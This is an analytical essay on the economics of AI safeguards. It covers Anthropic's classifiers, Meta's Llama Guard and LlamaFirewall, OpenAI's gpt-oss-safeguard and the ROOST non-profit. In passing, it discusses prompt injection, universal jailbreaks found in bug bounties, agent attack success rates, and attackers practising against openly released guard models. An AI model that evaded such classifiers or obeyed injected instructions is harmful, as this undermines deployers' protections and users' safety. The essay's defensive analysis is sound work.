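The largest return on a safeguard may be that the developer can sell the model at all. Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on managing dangerous capabilities, and wrote that they wanted safeguards that would enable wide deployment of scientifically capable models. If Anthropic would otherwise withhold a model, the extra sales from the safeguard, ΔS in the earlier inequality, are all the sales of that model, and an overhead of 23.7 per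 cent is small by comparison. Developers do sometimes withhold models. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations. But the company usually decides for itself what counts as safe enough, which weakens this incentive.

Business customers give closed developers another reason to pay for safeguards. In 2025, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, so either could have left soon after a scandal. They could also have left over high prices or too many refusals, which gave Anthropic a reason to limit its safeguards.

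Anthropic told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models had done no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would spend to avoid such losses, because a prospectus is partly a lawyers' list of everything that might go wrong. The second warning still matters for incentives, because if an accident at one developer can hurt the others, some of the benefit of Anthropic's own care goes to its rivals, and Anthropic has a selfish reason to make them safer.

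### Which tools they give away

OpenAI's Moderation API, which classifies content as harmful or not, is free for developers who build on its platform. This fits Spolsky's complement argument well, because a free classifier makes OpenAI's paid models cheaper to build on. The pharmacy, for example, can check its visitors' messages without buying or building its own classifier. OpenAI runs the service on its own servers, so it can change or withdraw the service at any time.

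Anthropic's auditing tools are harder to explain as complements. In October 2025 it published the code for Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and puts the model being tested into invented situations, while another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Two months later it published Bloom, which generates tests for whatever behaviour a researcher wants to measure. Both work on rivals' models as well as on Claude, so they do little to make Claude in particular more attractive, and they help outsiders find its faults.

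A better explanation is that rivals' accidents can also hurt Anthropic. If another developer uses Petri to catch a fault before release, Anthropic avoids a share of the backlash. It may also want the reputation, or the free research that outsiders will do with the tools. These motives are guesses, and the complement argument could still be part of the explanation if large customers prefer a supplier that invites inspection.

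Both companies keep the safeguards on their live services private. Anthropic has published its classifier method in some detail, including the probe's weight in the final score, but not the classifiers themselves. Under the complement argument, it has no reason to release them, because Claude's customers already get them with the model and a release would mainly help people who use other models. Security is another reason, and Sharma and colleagues say they left out certain details because of it. An attacker with a copy of the classifiers could test prompts against them privately until one got through, without risking an account ban. OpenAI has not released Safety Reasoner either, although gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of the same approach.

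Somebody running an open-weight model can use the idea for free but cannot get the finished product. They would have to generate the training data and pay for the attacks again. Tsoy's model predicts this kind of duplication when no fee links the developer to its users.

### Can anyone check the safeguards?

Private safeguards are hard to check. Outsiders can attack the live service, and Anthropic has paid them to do so, but Anthropic chose the questions, AI models graded the answers, and everyone who wrote the 2026 paper works at the company. To its credit, Anthropic has published some bad results. In *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it says that a bug bounty on the earlier design found one universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a subject. Cunningham and colleagues add that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks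 for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Giving outsiders more access is not enough if the developer controls what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about its safeguards, but its publication terms illustrate the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

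Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. That defence is less convincing for safeguards, since a rival that copied Anthropic's classifiers would mostly become safer. The argument about attackers is a better reason to withhold details of safeguards, but a trusted evaluator could still inspect them in private. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and verify its safety practices.

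### Pressure from competitors

Competition could also reduce spending on safety. Anthropic told investors that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, and that new models drive its revenue. On those terms, a classifier that allows a release is easier to justify than another month of testing that delays one. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

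Anthropic says in the draft prospectus that building reliable and secure AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". The classifiers offer some support for this, since pressure to cut costs and refusals produced a system that was far cheaper and, in Anthropic's own tests, also harder to break. But customers can see the price and the refusals, but not how many other people failed to get help with a weapon. OpenAI's habit of adjusting its policies after a launch creates a similar problem. If it relaxes them, outsiders cannot tell whether the risk turned out to be low or the checking expensive.

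Anthropic doesn't appear to trust the market entirely either. It warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own measures cannot fix. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments now need to go beyond the laws the company has supported, which require developers to describe their safety practices. Stricter rules would also make its competitors pay for work that Anthropic says it already does.

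## Meta: free safety tools alongside free Llama models

Meta collected no usage fees when it started letting businesses download its Llama models in July 2023. Advertising, which brought in about 98 per cent of Meta's revenue in 2024, paid for Llama and for a set of guardrails and tests that Meta gave away. In Tsoy's model, a developer that charges no access fee has no reason to spend anything on safety, so Meta must have had a reason that the model leaves out.

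### Why Meta gave Llama away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why the company released Llama for free in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to AI models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. After years of building apps under Apple's rules for its phones, he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model. He also expected outsiders to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, which suppliers then adopted as a standard.

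The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) describes doubters outside Meta who thought the company had arrived late and wanted to upset the market with a powerful free model. Their account is compatible with Zuckerberg's. A company that uses AI in its apps but does not sell it gains when AI gets cheaper, and also if its rivals lose their margins. This resembles Spolsky's argument about complements, with Meta's advertising business as the paid product. Both accounts call for caution, though, because the doubters were inferring a motive and Zuckerberg was promoting his own policy.

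Meta's annual reports also mention open release among the company's risks. Meta told investors that it might be unable to see or control what outsiders did with its AI, and that it could not guarantee its technical and contractual measures would prevent misuse. Misuse could therefore hurt Meta even though the company earned nothing from the people responsible. So L in the earlier inequality, the losses that a safety tool helps its maker avoid, was above zero.

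In his letter, Zuckerberg also connected the free models with the free guardrails, arguing that Llama, used with safety systems such as Llama Guard, would probably be safer than closed models. This argument was equally useful with cautious business customers and legislators.

### What Meta released

Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (7 December 2023) introduced the project as a way to "level the playing field" for developers who wanted to deploy generative AI responsibly. Meta started with a guard model and a set of cybersecurity tests, then added to them over the next 16 months.

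| Tool | First release | What it does | Kind of tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Classifies messages to and from a model as safe or unsafe | Deployer protection |
| CyberSecEval | December 2023 | Tests whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks | Public evaluation |
| Code Shield | April 2024 | Catches insecure code as a model produces it | Deployer protection |
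| Prompt Guard | July 2024 | Detects jailbreaks and prompt injections | Deployer protection |
| LlamaFirewall | April 2025 | Combines several checks to protect AI agents | Deployer protection |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) complained that Meta's Purple Llama material mentioned the problem only once and described it wrongly. He found this disappointing in a project about trustworthy AI. Meta later addressed the gap with Prompt Guard, a classifier small enough to run on every input with little computation.

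LlamaFirewall was the most ambitious of these tools. It runs Prompt Guard on incoming text and Code Shield on code, and adds a larger model that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that somebody has diverted it from the user's task. In Meta's tests on a public set of simulated attacks, Prompt Guard and the larger model together cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent. The agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 42.7 per cent instead of 47.7. The download is free, but a deployer would have to accept that loss and pay to run the larger model.

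None of the four guardrails can stop a person who downloads Llama to misuse it. CyberSecEval doesn't stop anyone either, but its results can embarrass a developer. In the first round of tests, the models Meta tested, including its own, suggested insecure code about 30 per cent of the time.

### One message through Llama Guard

Suppose the pharmacy runs its assistant on Llama, and a visitor asks how to get opioid tablets without a prescription. Before passing the question on, the pharmacy's software sends it to Llama Guard with a short instruction and a list of forbidden categories. The first version had six:

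- violence and hate
- sexual content
- criminal planning
- guns and illegal weapons
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm

Llama Guard is a language model, so its output is text. Here it should write "unsafe", followed by the code for controlled substances. The pharmacy can also use the model's probability for the word "unsafe" as a score and block only messages above a chosen threshold. If the question passes, the software can run the assistant's answer through the same check.

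The question about painkillers and blood thinners would pass, as it should, but an answer recommending a dangerous combination might also pass because none of the six categories covers bad medical advice. Meta added a category for specialised advice in later versions, but it could block advice that a pharmacy's assistant is partly meant to give. The pharmacy could remove that category from the list, but it would still have to build its own check for wrong doses without funding from Purple Llama.

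Meta built the first Llama Guard by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on part of a fairly small set of about 14,000 labelled examples, keeping the rest for testing. Meta compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service using a score that measures how well a classifier catches harmful messages without flagging harmless ones. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Test of user messages, 2023 | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service |
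|---|---|---|
| Meta's own test set | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| ToxicChat, a public set of real conversations | 0.626 | 0.588 |

The large lead in the first row is weak evidence that Llama Guard is better, since Meta wrote both the test and the categories Llama Guard was trained on. On OpenAI's test, the two companies' classifiers did about equally well. Llama Guard's score rose to 0.872, ahead of OpenAI's, when Meta added OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples to the prompt. This was a good result for a free model that anyone could adapt.

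Other free models soon overtook Meta's Llama Guard. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, reported that its free guard model WildGuard scored 89 out of 100 at spotting harmful prompts, against 56 for the first Llama Guard and 71 for the second. The institute built the test itself and included many disguised requests of the kind it had trained WildGuard to recognise, so the gap is probably smaller on other tests. Google also reported that its free ShieldGemma models beat Llama Guard on public benchmarks. Meta kept developing Llama Guard, and in April 2025 Hugging Face (2025) announced Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter version that checks images as well as text.

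Meta released the first Llama Guard under the Llama 2 licence, which allowed commercial use but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The pharmacy could use Llama Guard free of charge, even with another developer's model. Llama Guard therefore made Llama's competitors safer to adopt as well, the same weakness that Spolsky saw in Sun's promotion of Java. This probably mattered less to Meta than it would to a company that sold hosting, because Meta lost no sale when somebody chose a different free model. It did lose some of the outside improvements that Zuckerberg hoped for.

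The inequality is also easier to satisfy when C is small. Labelling about 14,000 examples and briefly training a model Meta already owned cannot have cost much by the company's standards. The later tools presumably cost more, but a modest benefit from any source would still have covered their cost.

### From Llama to Muse

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). The following April, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would also include new open models. *Life After Llama* describes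 concern at the change among the many developers who had built projects on Llama.

Meta's reasons for closing Muse Spark remain uncertain. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assessed the model's chemical and biological capabilities as probably "high risk" before safeguards, and cited several layers of protection in explaining the decision to release the model inside the Meta AI assistant. A developer can maintain such layers only on a service it controls, so the finding would have been a good reason to keep the weights private. Meta also had commercial reasons. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) says the company turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

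Meta also began selling access to its models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business. It priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most comparable models, and Zuckerberg criticised other laboratories for their "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on fees and subscriptions cannot do. A safety tool could now increase Meta's AI sales, but because the paid product is closed, Meta can install filters on its own servers and does not need to publish them.

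Four months after Muse Spark, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs agents on a personal computer. Meta released it on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no user threshold. Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words that day on Meta's philosophy of AI. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) treated the essay as another change of direction.

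On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Its licence has commercial restrictions and lets "many developers" use it free, which implies that others will need different terms. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Meta thus gives away some models and sells access to others, and the free ones are no longer its best.

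### What came with Muse Glimmer

Meta did pay to make Muse Glimmer itself safer. According to the model card in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses and penalises bad ones, to discourage breaches of its policies. Meta also trained the model to handle private information carefully.

The release did not include a guard model. Meta lists its contents as the weights in full and compressed forms, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up text generation. It strongly recommends "additional guardrails" but does not recommend any specific ones, including its own. In the card, Meta also says deployers should do their own safety testing and consider asking a person to confirm any action that an agent cannot undo.

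One sentence in the card suggests that Meta did use filters in its own tests. It describes evaluating systems that combined Muse Glimmer with "those safeguards" to screen prompts and responses, although the passage mentions no safeguards before that point. Meta's card for Llama 3.1 contained almost the same sentence, with Llama Guard 3 in place of "those safeguards". The most likely explanation is that somebody adapted the old text and removed the name. We can't tell from the wording whether Meta tested Muse Glimmer with Llama Guard, something newer or nothing at all.

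The omission matters for agents. On Siren AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents, 28.4 per cent of attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded, compared with 25.6 per cent for Google's similarly sized Gemma and 40.3 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. Meta had already built Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall to reduce such failures, but a small business that installs Muse Glimmer from the card would not learn about them there.

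In late August 2026, the safety section of Meta's developer site still had entries for Llama Protections and the Llama Defenders Program, next to its new Muse products. These entries show that Meta still offered the older tools, but they are little evidence of whether anyone was updating them. Attackers find new jailbreaks, and a guard model that nobody retrains gradually misses more of them. For Muse Spark Open, Meta announced "additional safety post-training", which again went into the weights, and mentioned no accompanying guard model, so that release does not settle whether Meta was maintaining the older tools.

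Meta continued to fund safety training for its open models and to list its Llama tools, but it released no new guardrail with Muse Glimmer. There is no good evidence of whether it was still maintaining the old ones.

### Customers or critics?

The simplest commercial explanation is that businesses hesitated to adopt Llama without guardrails, so Meta provided some. This fits the tools, most of which protect deployers who choose to use them. It also fits the prospective partners Meta named at the launch, including AWS, Google Cloud, IBM and Intel. These companies had computing services or chips to sell to Llama's users, so they stood to earn more directly from a safer Llama than Meta did.

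The weakness of this explanation is that it relies on an indirect benefit. For Meta to gain, safer deployments had to attract more developers, those developers had to improve Llama, and a better Llama had to eventually help Meta's apps. Each step is plausible, but no public figures show how many businesses chose Llama because of Llama Guard, or what their choice was worth to Meta.

The other explanation is that Meta was responding to governments and critics. Meta presented the first tools as helping with risks covered by the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House earlier that year. The launch also came in the same week that EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, though the timing is weaker evidence and proves nothing by itself. CyberSecEval fits this explanation particularly well, because a test of whether an assistant would help with a cyberattack is much more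 useful to a government worried about open weights than to a business such as a pharmacy.

Free guardrails would have done little for Meta's legal position in Europe. According to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but only if the licence has no user threshold and the model poses no systemic risk. Publishing a guard model changes neither the licence nor the model's risk classification. Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. If Meta released the tools with regulators in mind, it more likely meant them to support an argument against regulating open models than to comply with the rules.

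The two explanations probably each account for part of the spending. The customer explanation is stronger for Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, which do routine work that deployers would otherwise have to pay for. The political explanation is stronger for CyberSecEval. The first tools were cheap, so neither motive had to be strong, and a small change in Meta's priorities could end the arrangement without much loss to the company.

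Muse Glimmer is a poor test of which explanation is right. Llama Guard works with any model, so a company still courting businesses could reasonably have decided that they already had a guardrail. But the model card doesn't mention Llama Guard, though a company would have had good reason to mention it whether it was courting businesses or trying to reassure critics.

Muse Spark Open may be the more interesting case in future. Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Together AI and others sell access to it, so they are in the same position as Birch, the rival host that would have gained from Alder's free guard model. If Meta's commercial licence requires large hosts to pay, Meta could collect part of what such a tool would earn them. Otherwise the hosts could share the cost of the tool, perhaps through a non-profit such as ROOST, to which OpenAI has contributed a guard model.

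## OpenAI and ROOST: a safety model given to a shared non-profit

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that collects money and software from companies and foundations and publishes free safety tools for anyone to use. This arrangement resembles the deal in which Alder and its rival Birch could have split the cost of a guard model. OpenAI is one of ROOST's founding partners, and in October 2025 the two released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model.

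### Who pays for ROOST

ROOST launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It announced that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or about $7 million a year. François, the non-profit's founding president, puts the total at $28 million in her letter of thanks, *Launching ROOST*. She lists four companies among the founding partners (Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox) and five philanthropic backers: AI Collaborative, the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Project Liberty Institute and Eric Schmidt's organisations.

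François does not say how much each of them gave, which matters because the companies and the foundations have different reasons to pay. A company that considers only its own finances will not pay for E, the harm that strangers avoid, but a foundation can. François describes the foundations as working together to address a "market failure around safety technology".

Discord's reason is the easiest to understand, because it lost access to the safety start-up Smyte after Twitter bought it in 2018, as Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* recounts. A buyer can't cut off companies that already have a copy of an openly licensed tool. Discord also has less to fear from sharing than Alder did, since it sells a chat service and probably loses few customers when another website gets better moderation software.

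More than a dozen other organisations joined as launch partners, including Microsoft, Mozilla, Bluesky and Hugging Face. Some offered expertise or joint projects, but it is unclear which, if any, contributed money. A company can use everything ROOST publishes without joining, so the free-rider problem remains, and ROOST depends on backers who are willing to tolerate it. The original funding should last until early 2029 if ROOST spends it as planned. By mid-November 2026, no headline on ROOST's blog had announced further funding.

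### What ROOST has built

ROOST's two main tools are for websites where users post content. Discord donated the first, Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens and helps staff investigate abuse. ROOST acquired the second, Coop, from the company Cove. Coop gives moderators a queue of flagged posts to review. It can also check uploads against known child abuse images and send the legally required reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

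Donated software still needs engineers to fix and improve it. ROOST released version 1.0 of Osprey in January 2026 and version 1.1.0 later that year. By then, ROOST says, Osprey was processing more than 50 million events a day at Bluesky and other organisations. Version 1.0 of Coop followed in June. It needs less memory than before and no longer requires one of its databases, according to the show notes for Garnett's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, a podcast interview with ROOST's head of product. Those changes save money for adopters, who run Coop on their own servers. Discord presumably benefits too, since other people now help maintain software it once maintained alone.

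François wrote in *ROOST in Review* (December 2025) that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. She offered to help organisations license, package and maintain whatever they were willing to release. Coop 1.0 filled part of that gap. In November 2026 ROOST started a study of how accurately existing tools detect child abuse material, which adopters would need to know before relying on any of them.

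ROOST also runs a Model Community, where engineers and moderators share and discuss open safety models. Roblox, the French AI company Mistral, the Canadian research institute Mila and several smaller developers have added models they built. ROOST's budget therefore understates what its members have spent on free tools. It also overstates their spending on AI safety, because Osprey and Coop mostly help platforms deal with what people post. Of the tools ROOST has worked on, gpt-oss-safeguard is the most useful for checking an AI model's answers.

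### How the guard model applies a policy

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It is not trained on the policy itself, so changing the policy requires labelling new examples and retraining the classifier. Meta's Llama Guard was more flexible, but it came with Meta's categories. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes a policy and supplies it each time with the content to check. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a label and an explanation.

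OpenAI suggests that a video-game forum could use the model to find posts about cheating. The forum might define a cheat as software that gives a player an unfair advantage, forbid members from sharing or requesting cheats, and allow them to complain about cheaters. If a member then asked where to download a tool for seeing opponents through walls, the model should identify the tool as a cheat and the post as a request for one. It would return a 1 for a violation, the rule's number and a one-sentence explanation.

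The forum then decides whether its software deletes the post, sends it to a moderator or just keeps a record. If the forum later chooses to allow cheats in single-player games, it can add a sentence to the policy without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which ROOST helped prepare, recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and a few borderline examples. Early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page of text, was the best length. The guide also advises against words such as "usually", which don't specify the exceptions.

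The pharmacy from earlier could use this model to create the check for dangerous advice that the first Llama Guard lacked. But its policy should include the dose limits and drug interactions, because the model's factual knowledge is poor. Without internet access, the larger version answered 14 per cent of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test correctly and 82 per cent incorrectly.

### How well it works

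OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned from gpt-oss, its general-purpose open-weight model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with gpt-oss, with the reasoning version of GPT-5 and with OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner.

| Model | Correct under every policy at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
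|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (unreleased) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

For the first test, OpenAI gave each model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so a deployer can infer little from a score of 46.3 per cent about how well the model would apply a single policy written by the deployer.

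Comparing the models is more useful. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard beat GPT-5 by 3.1 percentage points, which is impressive for a model that OpenAI calls small by comparison, although OpenAI wrote the test and reports no margin of error. Extra training on safety judgements seems to have made a bigger difference, since the same model beat the gpt-oss version it was built from by 13.8 points. The scores were much closer on the two public tests, and GPT-5 was slightly ahead on ToxicChat. OpenAI measured ToxicChat performance with F1, which combines how much harmful content a classifier catches with how often its warnings are right. Meta used a different measure for Llama Guard, so the two companies' ToxicChat scores are not comparable.

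OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. Conventional classifiers are also faster and cheaper to run. The new model is a better choice when a harm is new, the rules keep changing or the deployer has too few examples to train a classifier. Many small businesses are in this position, but a large platform with years of moderation records may do better with its own classifier.

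### What OpenAI kept private

OpenAI's own services use Safety Reasoner, a model it did not release, so ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* overstates the case when it says the release lets everyone study a moderation model "currently used" in important products. Safety Reasoner scored 5.9 points higher than the released model on the multi-policy test, nearly twice the released model's lead over GPT-5.

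OpenAI also kept most of its policies private. In Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), Pistilli and Kaffee welcomed the release but pointed out that the policies and examples guiding OpenAI's own systems were still secret. Outsiders could see how the model reasoned about a rule, but not which rules OpenAI had chosen for its own users. Pistilli and Kaffee asked for shared definitions of harm, open tests and some influence for people outside the companies. They were friendly critics, since Hugging Face is a ROOST partner and Pistilli had helped present the model at its launch.

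There does not seem to have been a direct reply, but OpenAI later published six policies on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, which it introduced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026). OpenAI developed them with advice from the non-profit Common Sense Media and the organisation everyone.ai, and released them through ROOST's Model Community. It said the policies drew on its internal experience but did not reflect "the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards.

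A detailed policy on weapons could show an attacker which questions are barely allowed, which is a reason to keep it private. That reason is weaker for a policy on harassment or body image, where users have a fair claim to know the rules.

ROOST had already emphasised in its launch announcement that nobody using the model has to adopt OpenAI's standards. This answers at least part of the concern of John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who warned that OpenAI's view of safety could become the industry's. But OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts. If it trained the open version the same way, some of those experts' judgement will affect how the model reads an ambiguous policy.

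### Who pays after the download

The weights are free, but the deployer pays for the computer that runs them. The larger version needs an H100, an expensive NVIDIA chip for data centres. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, so some desktop machines can run it. Both versions generate reasoning before answering, so each check takes more computing than a conventional classifier needs.

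A hypothetical forum receives 2 million posts a day and rents chips for $3 an hour, each of which can check 500,000 posts a day. Checking every post takes four chips and costs about $105,000 a year. If a small classifier first picks out the 10% of posts that might break a rule, one chip is enough, and the cost falls to about $26,000.

OpenAI uses this kind of first stage itself and has still spent up to 16 per cent of its total computing on safety reasoning in some launches. But gpt-oss-safeguard does not come with a first-stage classifier. The forum would have to train one on labelled examples, which is the expense a written policy was supposed to avoid. OpenAI's free Moderation API could screen for common harms but would be little help with cheating in games. The forum may do better with a model contributed by another member of the Model Community, the safety company Musubi. That model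 has 1.7 billion parameters, also reads a written policy, and scores several categories in one pass.

Running costs might be one reason the larger version gets modest use. In August 2026, its Hugging Face page showed 5,595 monthly downloads, while Casper and colleagues reported more than three million a month for gpt-oss-120b. Downloads are a crude measure because a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. The smaller version may also be more popular. But the gap is wide enough that most people running gpt-oss probably don't pair it with the larger guard model.

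The model's maintenance is less certain than that of Osprey or Coop. OpenAI published the weights under its own name and did not hand the model over to ROOST, which had helped to test it and write the instructions. ROOST says the model can "never be withdrawn", which is true of copies people have already downloaded, but those copies will not adapt to new attacks without retraining. OpenAI commits on the model's download page to using community feedback in future releases, but gives no schedule. If OpenAI stopped updating the model, ROOST or anyone else could retrain it under the licence, but they would have to pay for the work.

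### A false sense of security?

Publishing a guard model also gives attackers a private copy to practise on, which Anthropic avoids by not releasing its classifiers. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, said in *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) that the release would make it easier to develop ways around this classifier and similar ones. A business that installs the model could therefore be wrong to assume it is safe.

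Other experts thought the release was worth the risk. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected short-term trouble but stronger defences in the long run, because researchers can study the weights as well as attackers can. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers succeed anyway, so a free tool that stops less determined ones is still useful. His argument holds for a shop whose chatbot might be rude to customers, but a deployer worried about a serious attack needs more than this model.

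OpenAI's representatives responded only by directing Nolan to the announcement and technical report. The report addresses jailbreaks, but OpenAI considers them less important here because it recommends the model for internal use, where users don't talk to it directly. This is not very reassuring, because the model receives the deployer's policy as a system message and the content to check as a user message, so an attacker can write one of the two messages.

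OpenAI tested whether user messages could make the models break a rule set in the system message. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model followed the rule 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the gpt-oss model it was built from. The smaller one followed it 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent for its original model. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, so the rates could be different when they classify content. It said more research was needed to explain the drop.

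Nolan also reports a suspicion that OpenAI wanted to weaken a rival. Businesses liked Anthropic's Claude partly because it was known for strong safeguards, and the investment firm Menlo Ventures had put Anthropic's share of business use at 32 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's 25 per cent. A free guard model might make such safeguards less of a selling point. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, and the guard model also works with Claude. But OpenAI already had the base model and the method, so, as with Llama Guard, even a small gain could have covered the cost.

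### Testing gpt-oss before release

OpenAI also paid for a different kind of safety work before it released gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, reports that OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for more testing. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, then measured how dangerous it had become. This is a sensible test for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can retrain it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release.

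OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and published it. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made this decision by internal standards and without outside oversight. They also call the comparison a moving target. Each new open-weight model raises the level of danger that the next developer can call normal, so a series of small increases could each pass the test.

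OpenAI was the natural party to pay for the evaluation, since only it had the weights before release. It also stood to gain from a favourable result. Its rivals had no obligation to pay for similar work, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

OpenAI saved money by not repeating the worst-case test for gpt-oss-safeguard. It reasoned that the earlier estimate still applied because it had trained the new models without additional biological or cybersecurity data. That seems reasonable for a fine-tuned classifier, though OpenAI again made the decision itself.

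### What the shared tools still lack

A test like this examines a model by itself. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system, which includes the filters, the application and the people running it. The report came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University funded and hosted in San Francisco in November 2024, three months before ROOST's launch. Its authors include François and Juliet Shen of ROOST, along with staff from Meta, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, so it is partly a statement of why ROOST's founders thought their tools were necessary.

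François and colleagues note that the available safety tools often duplicate each other or don't work together, which makes it more expensive for people using open models to assemble their own filters. Shared, compatible tools would lower that cost.

The report lists three main gaps: few safety tests for languages other than English or for images and sound, few defences against prompt injection and similar attacks on AI agents, and too few ways for the communities most affected by AI harms to take part.

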